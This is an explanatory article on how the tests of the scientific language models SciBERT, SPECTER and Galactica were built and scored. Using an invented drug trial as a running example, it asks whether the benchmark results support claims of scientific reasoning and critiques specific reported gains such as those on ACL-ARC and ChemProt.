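# Evaluating scientific reasoning in language models: what the tests of SciBERT, SPECTER and Galactica measured

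## What are these models, and what would a test of scientific reasoning have to show?

SciBERT, SPECTER and Galactica are language models for scientific text. A language model predicts missing text or the text that comes next. It is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called parameters. The three models came out between 2019 and 2022, each with its own set of tests, and researchers have taken the scores as evidence of how well machines handle science.

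SciBERT, the oldest of these models, was developed at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle by adapting an earlier general model called BERT to scientific papers (Beltagy, Lo and Cohan, *SCIBERT*, 2019). It takes a passage of scientific text and produces a list of 768 numbers for each word or word fragment. A second, much smaller program turns those numbers into an answer, such as a label that marks a word as the name of a disease.

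SPECTER followed a year later from the same institute and the University of Washington. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020) started from SciBERT and trained it further on the citations between papers. The model converts a paper's title and abstract into a single list of 768 numbers that represents the whole paper. A search engine can then compare two papers by measuring the distance between their lists.

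Galactica, which Meta AI released in November 2022, generates text. The user types a question, an unfinished sentence or a chemical formula, and the model continues with prose, equations, code or a citation. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that can "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge", so their claim included reasoning from the start. The claims for the earlier models were more modest. Beltagy and colleagues offered SciBERT as a resource for extracting information from papers, and Cohan and colleagues offered SPECTER for classifying, finding and recommending them.

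### Why scientific text got its own models and tests

General models had learned from other kinds of writing, none of which resembles a clinical abstract. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT at Google on books and English Wikipedia. Later, larger models learned mostly from web pages, and Taylor and colleagues point out that social media conversations made up half of the training text of PaLM, a 2022 Google model.

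Labels were even scarcer. For everyday text, researchers can pay members of the public to write questions and mark answers. Devlin and colleagues tested BERT partly on a set of about 100,000 questions that such workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. Scientific text needs annotators who understand it, and Beltagy and colleagues call labels for such text "difficult and expensive" to collect. For *PubMedQA*, Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) gathered more than 60,000 research questions from the titles of medical papers, but two M.D. candidates labelled only 1,000 of them.

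Training on unlabelled papers, which are plentiful, helps make up for the shortage of labelled examples, because a model that has already learned the patterns of scientific writing needs fewer of them. Models for scientific text also need their own tests, because a score on questions about Wikipedia gives little idea of how well a model handles protein names.

### The basic terms

One invented abstract, about a drug that does not exist, can illustrate most of the vocabulary:

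> Does tabrolol control blood pressure in adults with type 2 diabetes? We randomly assigned 200 adults with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure to tabrolol, a beta blocker, or a placebo for twelve weeks. Forty-five of the 100 patients on tabrolol reached normal blood pressure, compared with 25 of the 100 on placebo (p = 0.003). Ten patients on tabrolol and five on placebo stopped treatment because of dizziness.

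The p-value means that, if the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand. The authors' conclusion is left out on purpose.

A model takes in text as units called **tokens**, which are usually smaller than words (Mueller, 2026, *Words, Morphemes, and Characters*). "Patients" might be one token, while "tabrolol", which no vocabulary contains, might split into "tab", "rol" and "ol".

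**Pretraining** is the first, general training on a large body of text. It needs no labels, because the answers are already in the text. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, masked most of them, and trained BERT to predict the originals from the words on both sides. Given "patients on tabrolol [blank] a normal blood pressure", the model should predict "reached". **Fine-tuning** is further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task, such as a few thousand abstracts in which experts have marked every drug name.

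An **embedding** is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a program can compare texts by distance. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. If the tabrolol abstract were (3, 4), a trial of another beta blocker (3, 5) and a paper on galaxies (9, 12), the tabrolol abstract would be 1 unit from the other trial and 10 units from the galaxy paper.

An **encoder** turns text into numbers for another program to use. SciBERT and SPECTER are encoders, and they process each word using the words before and after it. Galactica is a **generator**, also called a decoder, which works only from left to right. Given "reached a normal blood", a generator predicts "pressure", adds it to the text, and predicts the next token.

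A generator can attempt a task without any fine-tuning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, set out the standard terms for this. In a **zero-shot** test, the prompt contains only the instruction and the question, such as the tabrolol abstract followed by "Did the drug work? Answer yes, no or maybe." In a **few-shot** test, several other abstracts with their correct answers come first. Brown and colleagues typically gave between 10 and 100 solved examples. Neither test changes the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning does.

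A **baseline** is the model or method with which researchers compare a new model. In PubMedQA, the correct answer to 55.2% of the labelled questions is "yes", so a program that always answers "yes" scores 55.2%. A model that scored 60% would do much better than random guessing among the three possible answers, but only 4.8 percentage points better than this baseline.

**F1** is a score from 0 to 100 for labelling tasks. Suppose a set of abstracts contains 12 drug names, and a model marks 8 words as drug names, 6 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the right labels that it finds, is 6/12, or 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

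F1 = 2 × 75 × 50 / (75 + 50) = 60

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure than the ordinary average (62.5 here) is, so a model cannot get a high F1 just by marking every word as a drug.

**MAP** and **nDCG** are scores for ranked lists. Suppose a model ranks five papers, and the two that are related to the tabrolol trial come first and fourth. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each related paper (1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth), which is 0.75. MAP, mean average precision, is the mean of this figure over many such lists. For nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain, each related paper adds 1/log₂(rank + 1) to a total, which here is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. Dividing this by the total for the best possible order, 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, gives a score of 0.88. Both measures equal 1 when all the related papers are at the top, and both are often reported multiplied by 100.

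### Scientific reasoning and six demands

Researchers define scientific reasoning differently. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as competence in handling scientific evidence, and borrows a questionnaire that works even for people with no scientific background. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes it from understanding and retrieving knowledge, and ties it to breaking a problem down, applying scientific laws and calculating. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) divides it by the type of question a scientist asks about data, from describing the data to explaining a mechanism.

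Scientific reasoning can be defined as reaching a scientific conclusion that the input does not state, by combining evidence, rules or several steps. This definition covers most of this ground, and a test can check for it. It is narrow, since it leaves out remembering a fact and finding a sentence on the page, though both are useful. Tests of scientific language models often require those two abilities, so it helps to sort the tests by what a model must do to pass them. There are six such demands, and the tabrolol abstract can illustrate each.

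When the task is to label words or sentences, the model marks "tabrolol" as a drug and "type 2 diabetes" as a disease, or tags the sentence with the 45 and 25 patients as a result. It can get every label right without determining whether the drug worked.

In tests of judging which papers are related, the model receives the tabrolol abstract and a set of other papers, and must rank trials of blood pressure drugs above papers on galaxies. It can often do this by matching topics, even if two trials contradict each other.

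Some questions, such as "What do beta blockers block?", test whether a model can recall facts. The abstract doesn't contain the answer, which is the beta receptors through which adrenaline acts, so the model must have learned it during training.

One kind of scientific reasoning is *drawing a conclusion from supplied evidence*. To decide whether tabrolol controlled blood pressure better than the placebo, a model has to compare 45 with 25, take account of the p-value and the random assignment, and answer "yes" without seeing the paper's conclusion. Jin and colleagues designed PubMedQA to test this by removing the conclusion from each abstract, a setting they called "reasoning-required". In their easier "reasoning-free" setting, the model sees the conclusion and only has to turn it into yes, no or maybe. Even the harder setting varies in difficulty. Of 200 examples they analysed, 75.5% contained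 a phrase such as "significantly lower" that already interprets the numbers, which can make the question close to a reading exercise. Another 21% gave only numbers.

Some scientific problems take several steps to solve. One is to work out how many patients doctors must treat with tabrolol for one more to benefit, and how many for one more to quit because of a side effect. The drug brings 20 more patients per 100 to a normal blood pressure, so doctors must treat 5 for one more to reach it. It makes 5 more per 100 quit because of dizziness, so they must treat 20 for one more to quit. Taylor and colleagues give an example from physics, finding the force needed to lift a 35 mm needle off water. The solver recalls that surface tension is force divided by length, doubles the needle's length because the water pulls on both sides, and multiplies by the surface tension to get 0.0051 newtons.

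Researchers often have to judge which option will work best before anyone has tested it, such as which of four drugs to add to tabrolol in a trial to help the most patients. Unlike an exam question, whose author already knows the answer, this can be settled only by measurement. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) test this kind of judgement with real laboratory experiments. An AI agent, a model that can also search the web and run code, receives the set-up and must rank the candidates by an outcome available only to the grading program. In one task, it ranks thirteen versions of a chemical reaction, which differ in a single additive, by yield. Of the 116 tasks, 100 come from published papers whose results the agent may not look up, and 16 come from unpublished experiments. The designers avoided series in which the outcome simply rises or falls with one quantity,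 because a model can score well by extending the trend, as it could when ranking three doses of tabrolol.

*SciPredict* (2026), a similar benchmark of 405 tasks from physics, biology and chemistry, treats prediction as separate from knowledge and reasoning. Under the definition above, a prediction can count as reasoning because it is a conclusion that the input does not state. However, a rule of thumb or a lucky guess can produce the same answer.

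The definition therefore includes drawing conclusions, solving problems in steps and making research judgements, but excludes labelling, judging relatedness and recalling facts. The ability a question tests also depends on the model's training data. If the worked answer to the dizziness problem was in that data, the model can reproduce it, and the problem then tests recall instead of problem-solving. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data *data leakage*.

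*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* warns against mistaking a successful computation for a valid scientific claim. A model could calculate the 20-point gap correctly and then conclude that tabrolol prevents strokes, even though the trial did not measure strokes.

### Construct validity

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) introduced the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

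For example, children who know many words tend to understand what they read, so a teacher might treat a vocabulary score as a measure of understanding. This works fairly well for most children, but it fails for a child who has memorised the word list, and fails completely for an electronic dictionary, which would get full marks. In both cases the test still measures whether the test-taker can match words to meanings, but the teacher would be wrong to infer understanding from the score.

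*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, describes a chain with four links: the phenomenon, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim based on the score. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. The claim that a model reasons mathematically holds only if the earlier links hold. One of the review's examples of a useful boundary on what counts as reasoning is to exclude repeating memorised answers.

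*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains how researchers can use more than one test to check whether scores reflect a particular ability. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together across many models, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a geography or history quiz (discriminant validity). If all the scores rise and fall together, the benchmarks may reflect something general, such as model size, and give no grounds for claiming a separate mathematical ability.

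A single test can include its own checks. Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring the background knowledge a task needs, so that a model unfamiliar with the term "placebo" is not judged unable to weigh evidence. Kearns notes that even changing the names in an arithmetic problem can sharply shift a model's score. The tabrolol abstract could be altered to check for this. If a model draws its conclusion from the evidence, its answer should change when the 45 and the 25 are swapped, and stay the same when only the drug's name changes.

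## What did SciBERT's tests measure?

Beltagy and colleagues built SciBERT at the smaller of BERT's two standard sizes, with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. The network represents each token in a text as a list of numbers. Each layer recalculates every token's list by mixing in the lists of the other tokens in the passage, and training determines how much weight each one gets. By the last layer, the list for "pressure" in the tabrolol abstract reflects the word "blood" before it, so it differs from the list for "pressure" in a paper on volcanoes.

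In pretraining, SciBERT learns to predict hidden tokens, as BERT does. Of the tokens picked for prediction, the program blanks out 80%, swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. The model also predicts whether one sentence followed another in the source. Both tasks teach it how scientists write, but neither penalises it for learning from a paper whose result is wrong.

SciBERT was trained on a random sample of 1.14 million papers from Semantic Scholar, a large database of scientific papers. Biomedical papers made up 82% of the sample and computer science papers 18%. Beltagy and colleagues used the full text, an average of 2,769 tokens per paper and 3.17 billion in total. BERT was trained on nearly the same amount, about 3.3 billion tokens, so comparing the two models mostly shows the effect of the kind of text.

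SciBERT also has a new vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments, built from the scientific papers it was trained on. About 12,600 of these entries (42%) also appear in BERT's vocabulary. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) give examples of the difference in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*. BERT breaks "lymphoma" into four pieces (l-ym-ph-oma), while SciBERT has a single entry for it. SciBERT still lacks many medical words, and splits the drug name "naloxone" into "nal", "oxo" and "ne".

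### Five kinds of labelling

Beltagy and colleagues tested the model on ten datasets, which cover five types of task.

*Named entity recognition* means finding names in a text and sorting them by type. The model tags every token. In "adults with type 2 diabetes", it should tag "type" as the start of a disease name, "2" and "diabetes" as its continuation, and the other words as outside any name. The BC5CDR, JNLPBA and NCBI-disease datasets cover chemicals, diseases, proteins and cells, and SciERC covers technical terms in computer science abstracts.

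*PICO extraction* does the same for the participants, interventions, comparisons and outcomes of a clinical trial. In the tabrolol abstract, the participants are the 200 adults with diabetes and high blood pressure, the intervention is tabrolol, the comparison is the placebo, and the outcome is normal blood pressure. A model could tag all four correctly even if someone swapped the 45 and the 25.

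*Text classification* assigns one label to a whole sentence or title. In two datasets, ACL-ARC and SciCite, the label is the reason one paper cites another. *Leveraging GANs for citation intent classification* (Bezerra, Silva and Amancio, 2025) gives an example for each ACL-ARC label. A sentence saying that the writers extract words "in the manner described by Magerman (1994)" is labelled "uses", because they use Magerman's method. In the third dataset, Paper Field, the label is which of seven fields, such as economics or medicine, a paper's title belongs to.

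*Relation classification* gives the model a sentence with two names marked and asks how they are related. If the sentence were "Tabrolol blocks the beta-1 receptor", the label would be "antagonist", the term for a chemical that blocks a receptor. The pairs are chemicals and proteins in ChemProt, and computer science terms in SciERC.

*Dependency parsing* is the task of identifying the grammatical links between words. In "Ten patients stopped treatment", the model should link "patients" to "stopped" as its subject, "treatment" to "stopped" as its object, and "ten" to "patients". The test on the GENIA dataset measures how many words in biomedical abstracts a model links correctly.

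All five require the labelling described earlier. The evidence for each label is in the wording of the input, often in just one or two words. *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (Cohan, Ammar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SciCite, examined which words its own pre-BERT models weighted most heavily. For one ACL-ARC sentence about future work, the better model gave most weight to the words around "future" and chose the right label, while the weaker one gave most weight to "compare" and chose "comparison".

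### The scores

The table gives the results after fine-tuning. All are F1 scores except GENIA's, which is the percentage of words with the right link and label. "Previous best" is the highest earlier score that Beltagy and colleagues found.

| Dataset | Task | Previous best | BERT | SciBERT | Gain over BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | entities | 88.85 | 86.72 | 90.01 | +3.29 |
| JNLPBA | entities | 78.58 | 76.09 | 77.28 | +1.19 |
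| NCBI-disease | entities | 89.36 | 86.88 | 88.57 | +1.69 |
| EBM-NLP | PICO | 66.30 | 71.53 | 72.28 | +0.75 |
| GENIA | parsing | 91.92 | 90.33 | 90.43 | +0.10 |
| ChemProt | relations | 76.68 | 79.14 | 83.64 | +4.50 |
| SciERC | entities | 64.20 | 65.24 | 67.57 | +2.33 |
| SciERC | relations | none comparable | 78.71 | 79.97 | +1.26 |
| ACL-ARC | citation intent | 67.9 | 63.91 | 70.98 | +7.07 |
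| Paper Field | field of a title | none | 65.37 | 65.71 | +0.34 |
| SciCite | citation intent | 84.0 | 84.85 | 85.49 | +0.64 |
| **Average** | | | **77.16** | **79.27** | **+2.11** |

SciBERT beat BERT in every row of the results table, set a new best score in six, and fell short of the previous best in three. On JNLPBA, the previous best was a combination of several models that had also trained on other datasets. On NCBI-disease it was BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, and on GENIA it was a parser that also received each word's part of speech.

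On four of the six tests where SciBERT set a new best score (EBM-NLP, ChemProt, SciERC entities and SciCite), ordinary BERT also beat the previous best. On EBM-NLP, SciBERT beat the old record by 5.98 points and ordinary BERT beat it by 5.23, so most of the improvement came from BERT's method and 0.75 points came from pretraining on scientific text.

### What the averages hide

Two datasets, ACL-ARC and ChemProt, account for 11.57 of the 23.16 points gained across the eleven rows, or half the total. The other nine rows gained an average of 1.29 points.

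Beltagy and colleagues also report averages by field: 1.92 points for biomedicine, 3.55 for computer science, and 0.49 for the two datasets that span several fields. This seems to show that scientific pretraining helped most in computer science, which is odd, because only 18% of the papers came from that field. The working is short:

(7.07 + 2.33 + 1.26) / 3 = 3.55

Without ACL-ARC, the average is (2.33 + 1.26) / 2, or about 1.8, slightly below the figure for biomedicine. The ranking of the two fields therefore depends on that one dataset.

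ACL-ARC is also very small. Its test set has 139 sentences, according to Cohan and colleagues: 71 background, 26 uses, 25 comparisons, 7 motivation, 5 extension and 5 future work. The score is a macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the six labels, so the five extension sentences count for as much as the 71 background ones.

The model with the previous best score found three of the five extension sentences and wrongly gave that label to one other sentence, so its precision was 75%, its recall 60%, and its F1 for the label 66.7. If it had found one more, all three figures would be 80. The label's F1 would rise by 13.3 points and the macro F1 by a sixth of that, or 2.2 points. Three or four such sentences could produce SciBERT's whole lead of 7.07 points over BERT.

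Chance in training can shift the score by a similar amount. Fine-tuning starts from partly random settings, so two runs on the same data give different models. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) reports that five runs of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had a standard deviation of 5.8 points on ACL-ARC, but only 0.1 on a dataset with about 30,000 test sentences. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) fine-tuned the last two layers of SciBERT five times and tested it on 92 of the 139 sentences. The scores ran from 64.6 to 74.6, a wider range than the gap between SciBERT and BERT. Beltagy and colleagues averaged several runs, which reduces this noise but not the uncertainty from testing on the same small set of sentences each time.

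Pretraining on scientific text probably helps on this task. When Gururangan and colleagues gave RoBERTa further pretraining on computer science papers, its ACL-ARC score rose from 63.0 to 75.4, while further pretraining on news raised it only to 66.4. The size of SciBERT's gain is much less certain. On SciCite, a nearly identical task with 1,861 test sentences, the gain was 0.64 points. Part of the difference may come from SciCite's larger training set, which leaves less for pretraining to add.

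### The comparison with BioBERT

BioBERT was the closest rival. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *BioBERT*, started from the finished BERT model and continued its pretraining on biomedical abstracts and papers, a collection of 18 billion words. They kept BERT's vocabulary so that they could reuse its parameters. Beltagy and colleagues compared their results with the published BioBERT scores on four datasets:

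| Dataset | BioBERT | SciBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 88.85 | 90.01 | +1.16 |
| JNLPBA | 77.59 | 77.28 | −0.31 |
| NCBI-disease | 89.36 | 88.57 | −0.79 |
| ChemProt | 76.68 | 83.64 | +6.96 |

SciBERT leads by an average of 1.76 points, but by only 0.02 without ChemProt. The ChemProt comparison is unsound because the two models were tested on different versions of the dataset. An appendix to *Can NLI Provide Proper Indirect Supervision for Low-resource Biomedical Relation Extraction?* (2022) describes both. The usual version has 15,745 test pairs, and a model must choose among five relations and "no relation". SciBERT's version has 3,449 test pairs and 13 relations. It seems to leave out the pairs with no relation, because its training, development and test sets add up to 10,045 pairs, almost exactly the 10,031 true relations that Lee and colleagues count in the dataset.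 That would remove a hard part of the task, noticing when a sentence mentions a chemical and a protein without relating them.

SciBERT's lead disappears on the usual version. *Can NLI Provide Proper Indirect Supervision for Low-resource Biomedical Relation Extraction?* reports 74.93 for SciBERT and 76.46 for BioBERT. Gu and colleagues, who fine-tuned both models with the same procedure, got 75.24 and 76.14. In their tests, SciBERT also lost its advantage on BC5CDR, which they split into chemicals and diseases. Between the model versions that distinguish capital letters, BioBERT was slightly ahead on chemicals (92.85 to 92.51), and the two tied on diseases at 84.70.

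SciBERT still did well for the size of its corpus, coming close to a model trained on roughly six times as much text. But its apparent win on ChemProt, by far the largest in the comparison, came from a difference between datasets.

### Vocabulary, fine-tuning and given names

To find out how much the new vocabulary contributed, Beltagy and colleagues also trained a SciBERT that used BERT's vocabulary. The version with the scientific vocabulary scored 0.60 points higher on average, with gains of 0.76 in biomedicine, 0.61 in computer science and 0.11 on the datasets that span several fields. Since the total gain over BERT was 2.11 points, they suspected that most of it came from training on scientific papers.

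However, the version with the old vocabulary began from BERT's trained parameters, while the version with the new vocabulary had to start from scratch because its tokens were different. The 0.60 points therefore combine the effects of better tokens and a different starting point, and this experiment cannot separate them.

Fine-tuning made a larger difference to scores than the choice between SciBERT and BERT. Beltagy and colleagues either fine-tuned each model's whole network on the labelled examples or kept its parameters frozen and trained only a smaller network that took its embeddings as input. Fine-tuning added an average of 3.25 points for SciBERT and 3.58 for BERT, while the gap between the two fine-tuned models was 2.11 points. They report that fine-tuned BERT matched or beat frozen SciBERT on every dataset except BC5CDR and SciCite.

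The frozen results also add to the doubts about ACL-ARC. SciBERT's largest gain over BERT after fine-tuning was on this dataset, but with both models frozen it scored 60.74 and BERT scored 62.04.

The SciERC relation score of 79.97 is not comparable with scores from earlier work on this dataset, as Beltagy and colleagues point out. The earlier work required a model to find the technical terms in an abstract and then work out how they were related, so missing a term also meant missing every relation that involved it. Beltagy and colleagues supplied the correct terms and asked only for the relation.

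Results on ChemProt suggest how much this help raises scores. In *End-to-End Models for Chemical-Protein Interaction Extraction* (2023), SciBERT-based models also had to find the chemicals and proteins, and their relation F1 was about 66. Gu and colleagues reported about 75 with the names supplied. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the nine-point gap is more than four times SciBERT's average gain over BERT.

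### Claims about SciBERT

Beltagy and colleagues claimed better performance "on a range of NLP [natural language processing] tasks in the scientific domain", which is about as much as these tests can support. The ability they named is nearly the same as the ability they tested, as construct validity requires. The weaknesses are in the size of some gains and the fairness of some comparisons.

Other papers have described these models in broader terms. *Encoder Fine-tuning with Stochastic Sampling Outperforms Open-weight GPT in Astronomy Knowledge Extraction* (2025) describes SciBERT as designed to enhance "natural language understanding" in science. In this field the phrase often just means tasks like those above, but an outside reader could easily take it to mean that the model understands science. Lee and colleagues went further about BioBERT, writing that biomedical pretraining "helps it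 to understand complex biomedical texts". Their evidence was better scores at finding names, classifying relations and picking out answers in a passage. Bezerra and colleagues say SciBERT's results on citation intent highlight the importance of pretraining on text from the same domain. They may be right about pretraining, but SciBERT's own evidence on citation intent is the uncertain gain on ACL-ARC and a gain of 0.64 points on SciCite.

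Gu and colleagues collected thirteen biomedical datasets into the Biomedical Language Understanding & Reasoning Benchmark (BLURB), whose name brought the word "reasoning" into SciBERT's evaluation. Nine of the datasets test whether a model can label entities, trial elements or relations, one tests whether it can identify a document's topics, and one tests whether it can judge the similarity of two sentences. Only two test question answering. SciBERT's overall BLURB score of 78.86 therefore mostly measures labelling rather than reasoning.

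One of those two question sets is PubMedQA, which tests whether a model can draw conclusions from medical abstracts. SciBERT averaged 57.38% on it over ten runs, compared with 51.62% for BERT. That gain is larger than on most of SciBERT's own tests, but SciBERT still scored only about two points above the baseline of always answering "yes", even though it labels diseases with an F1 of about 85. Gu and colleagues warn that results on this small dataset vary a lot between runs, and a version of SciBERT that distinguishes capital letters scored only 51.40%.

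Results from newer models are further evidence that labelling and reasoning are separate abilities. Bezerra and Amancio compared fine-tuned SciBERT with eight openly available generators from 2024 and 2025. The generators had 8 to 20 billion parameters and received only instructions and at most six examples. SciBERT, with about a hundredth of the parameters, averaged 68.6 on ACL-ARC and scored 84.1 on SciCite, compared with 61.7 and 75.8 for the best generator. Generators that wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering were no more accurate than those that answered directly, and they took at least 22 times as long per sentence as the fastest model. The study did not include the largest models, and a generator that other researchers had fine-tuned on SciCite reached 86.8 on the full test set. Still, the results suggest that thousands of labelled examples help more on this task than extra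 reasoning does, probably because they show a model how the annotators distinguished the labels.

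## How does SPECTER compare papers, and what did its benchmark reward?

SciBERT's separate lists for each token suit labelling, but a search engine that suggests related papers needs one list per paper. SciBERT was also pretrained to predict hidden words, which never requires comparing two papers, so related papers, such as two trials of beta blockers, can end up with lists that are far apart.

To avoid relying on annotators, Cohan and colleagues used citations as a signal of which papers are related. Researchers usually cite a paper because it bears on their own work, and databases already record millions of citations. SPECTER starts from SciBERT, and its training moves the embeddings of two papers closer together when one cites the other.

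### Training on triplets

SPECTER reads up to 512 tokens of a paper's title and abstract, with a special marker token at the start. By the last layer, the marker's list of numbers reflects all the other tokens, so it can represent the whole paper. The SPECTER paper describes using this list as the embedding. In a correction on the model's code page, Cohan and colleagues said their program had instead averaged the lists of all the tokens. A version they released later uses the marker's list and performs about as well.

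Each training example is a triplet: a query paper (Q), a paper that the query cites (the positive, P+) and a paper that it does not cite (the negative, P−). The program embeds all three, measures the straight-line distance d from the query to each of the others, and computes a loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = max(d(Q, P+) − d(Q, P−) + 1, 0)

Suppose the query is the tabrolol trial, the positive is an earlier trial of another beta blocker, and the negative is a paper on galaxies. If the distances are 3.0 to the earlier trial and 3.5 to the galaxy paper, the loss is 3.0 − 3.5 + 1 = 0.5. The earlier trial is already closer, but by less than the required margin of 1, so training adjusts the parameters to widen the gap. If the galaxy paper is 4.2 away, the sum is 3.0 − 4.2 + 1 = −0.2, so the loss is 0 and this triplet doesn't change the parameters.

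The margin also keeps a model from getting a perfect loss by giving every paper the same embedding. Both distances would then be 0, so without the "+ 1" the loss would be 0 too.

The model soon learns to place papers on galaxies far from a medical query, so their loss falls to 0 and they stop being useful as negatives. Cohan and colleagues therefore added *hard negatives*, which are papers that a cited paper cites but the query doesn't. The earlier beta blocker trial might cite a study of how accurately home monitors measure blood pressure, which the tabrolol researchers had no reason to cite. That study shares much of the tabrolol trial's vocabulary, so the model has to learn a finer distinction to place it further away than the earlier trial. Each query paper got up to five triplets, two with hard negatives and three with random ones. About 146,000 query papers produced 684,000 triplets,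 and two passes through them took two to four days on one graphics processor.

The loss treats every citation alike. Ostendorff, Rethmeier and colleagues (2022), in *Neighborhood Contrastive Learning for Scientific Document Representations with Citation Embeddings*, point out that authors sometimes cite out of politeness, and that very similar papers often don't cite each other. If the tabrolol paper cited the earlier trial to dispute it, training would still move their embeddings closer together. Ostendorff and colleagues also note that SPECTER's triplets use citations in only one direction. A later review that cites the tabrolol paper could be used as a negative example for it, although the two count as related when the review is the query.

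Once trained, SPECTER needs only a title and abstract, so it can embed a paper before anyone has cited it. The Allen Institute used it in its search engine, Semantic Scholar. According to *SPECTER2* (Singh, 2023), the search engine used SPECTER's embeddings to personalise research feeds, distinguish authors who share a name, and group papers.

### The seven tasks in SciDocs

Cohan and colleagues released SPECTER with a benchmark, SciDocs. The seven SciDocs tasks use each model's embeddings without further training of the model itself.

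In two tasks, a simple classifier sorts papers into classes. It learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in an embedding. The first task has 23,000 medical papers in 11 disease classes, from cancer (23.3% of the papers) to hepatitis (1.7%). The second has 25,000 papers in 19 fields, from art to sociology. The score is F1, averaged over the classes. Each medical paper has a single class, so the tabrolol trial would count as either diabetes or cardiovascular disease, though it concerns both.

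Four tasks are about ranking. Each has about 1,000 query papers, and each query comes with up to 5 related papers and 25 random ones. The program sorts these 30 candidates by their distance from the query, and the score is higher the nearer the related papers come to the top. The tasks differ only in what makes a paper "related":

- In *direct citation*, the query cites it.
- In *co-citation*, other papers often cite it together with the query.
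- In *co-views*, users of an academic search engine often looked at it and the query in the same session.
- In *co-reads*, users often opened the PDFs of both.

The ranking program learns nothing from examples. It simply uses the raw distances.

In the *recommendation* task, a program reorders a list of papers suggested by a search engine, and it scores well if the paper that a user clicked comes near the top. People tend to click whatever is at the top of a list, so Cohan and colleagues estimated this bias by swapping results and corrected the scores for it. The embeddings have a small part in this task, because the neural network that ranks the papers uses ten features and only one is the similarity between two embeddings. The others come from titles, authors, dates and citations. The network was trained on 4,000 clicks and tested on another 1,000. The original paper gave the training number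 as 20,000, which the Allen Institute later corrected.

### The scores

Cohan and colleagues compared SPECTER with nine other ways of embedding papers. The table shows five of them. To save space, it leaves out five of the twelve scores, but the average covers all twelve.

| Method | Field (F1) | Disease (F1) | Co-views (MAP) | Co-reads (MAP) | Citation (MAP) | Co-citation (MAP) | Recommendation (nDCG) | Average |
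|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 4.8 | 9.4 | 25.2 | 25.6 | 25.1 | 24.9 | 51.3 | 32.5 |
| SciBERT | 79.7 | 80.7 | 50.7 | 47.7 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 59.6 |
| SIF | 78.4 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 53.4 | 75.9 |
| Citeomatic | 67.1 | 75.7 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 86.3 | 84.4 | 52.5 | 76.0 |
| SGC | 76.8 | 82.7 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.1 | 52.7 | 76.9 |
| SPECTER | 82.0 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 53.9 | 80.0 |

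SIF represents a paper as a weighted sum of its word vectors and ignores word order. Citeomatic also represents a paper by its words, but learns from citations. SGC starts from SIF's embeddings and blends each paper's embedding with those of its neighbours in the citation network.

SPECTER has the best score on every task except direct citation, where SGC leads by 3.3 points. SGC has an advantage there because it works from the citation network itself. Cohan and colleagues removed the links being tested, but SGC could still use many of the links around them. It could not embed a new paper that nobody had cited. SGC's lead also depends on the version of SPECTER. The released version scores 92.0 on direct citation, just above SGC, and averages 80.5, but it scores 79.4 on the field task, just below SciBERT.

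SPECTER's advantage over SciBERT varies enormously from task to task. It is 2.3 points when the task is to name a paper's field, and 40 points when the task is to rank cited papers. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two kinds of task use the embeddings. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, the first reflecting the topic and the second reflecting something irrelevant, such as the length of the abstract:

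- the tabrolol trial: (1, 20)
- another beta blocker trial: (1, 60)
- a paper on galaxies: (9, 22)

A classifier can learn to ignore the second number and separate medicine from astronomy perfectly. Raw distance counts both numbers equally, so the tabrolol trial is 40 units from the other trial and only about 8 from the galaxy paper. So SciBERT's embeddings may contain a paper's topic and still rank papers badly. SPECTER's training works directly on distance, which the four ranking tasks also measure.

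A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Asymmetric Within-Document Predictive Learning for Scientific Document Representation*, Zuo, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2026) ran SciBERT on the same ranking tasks without further training, but averaged the vectors of all its tokens and scaled every embedding to the same length. Its citation MAP was 66.0, up from 48.3 in the original table, while SPECTER scored 92.3. Over the four ranking tasks, SPECTER's average lead in MAP was about 19 points, roughly half the 37 points in the original results. Cohan and colleagues had also tried averaging SciBERT's tokens and found it slightly worse, so the scaling may explain most of the improvement.

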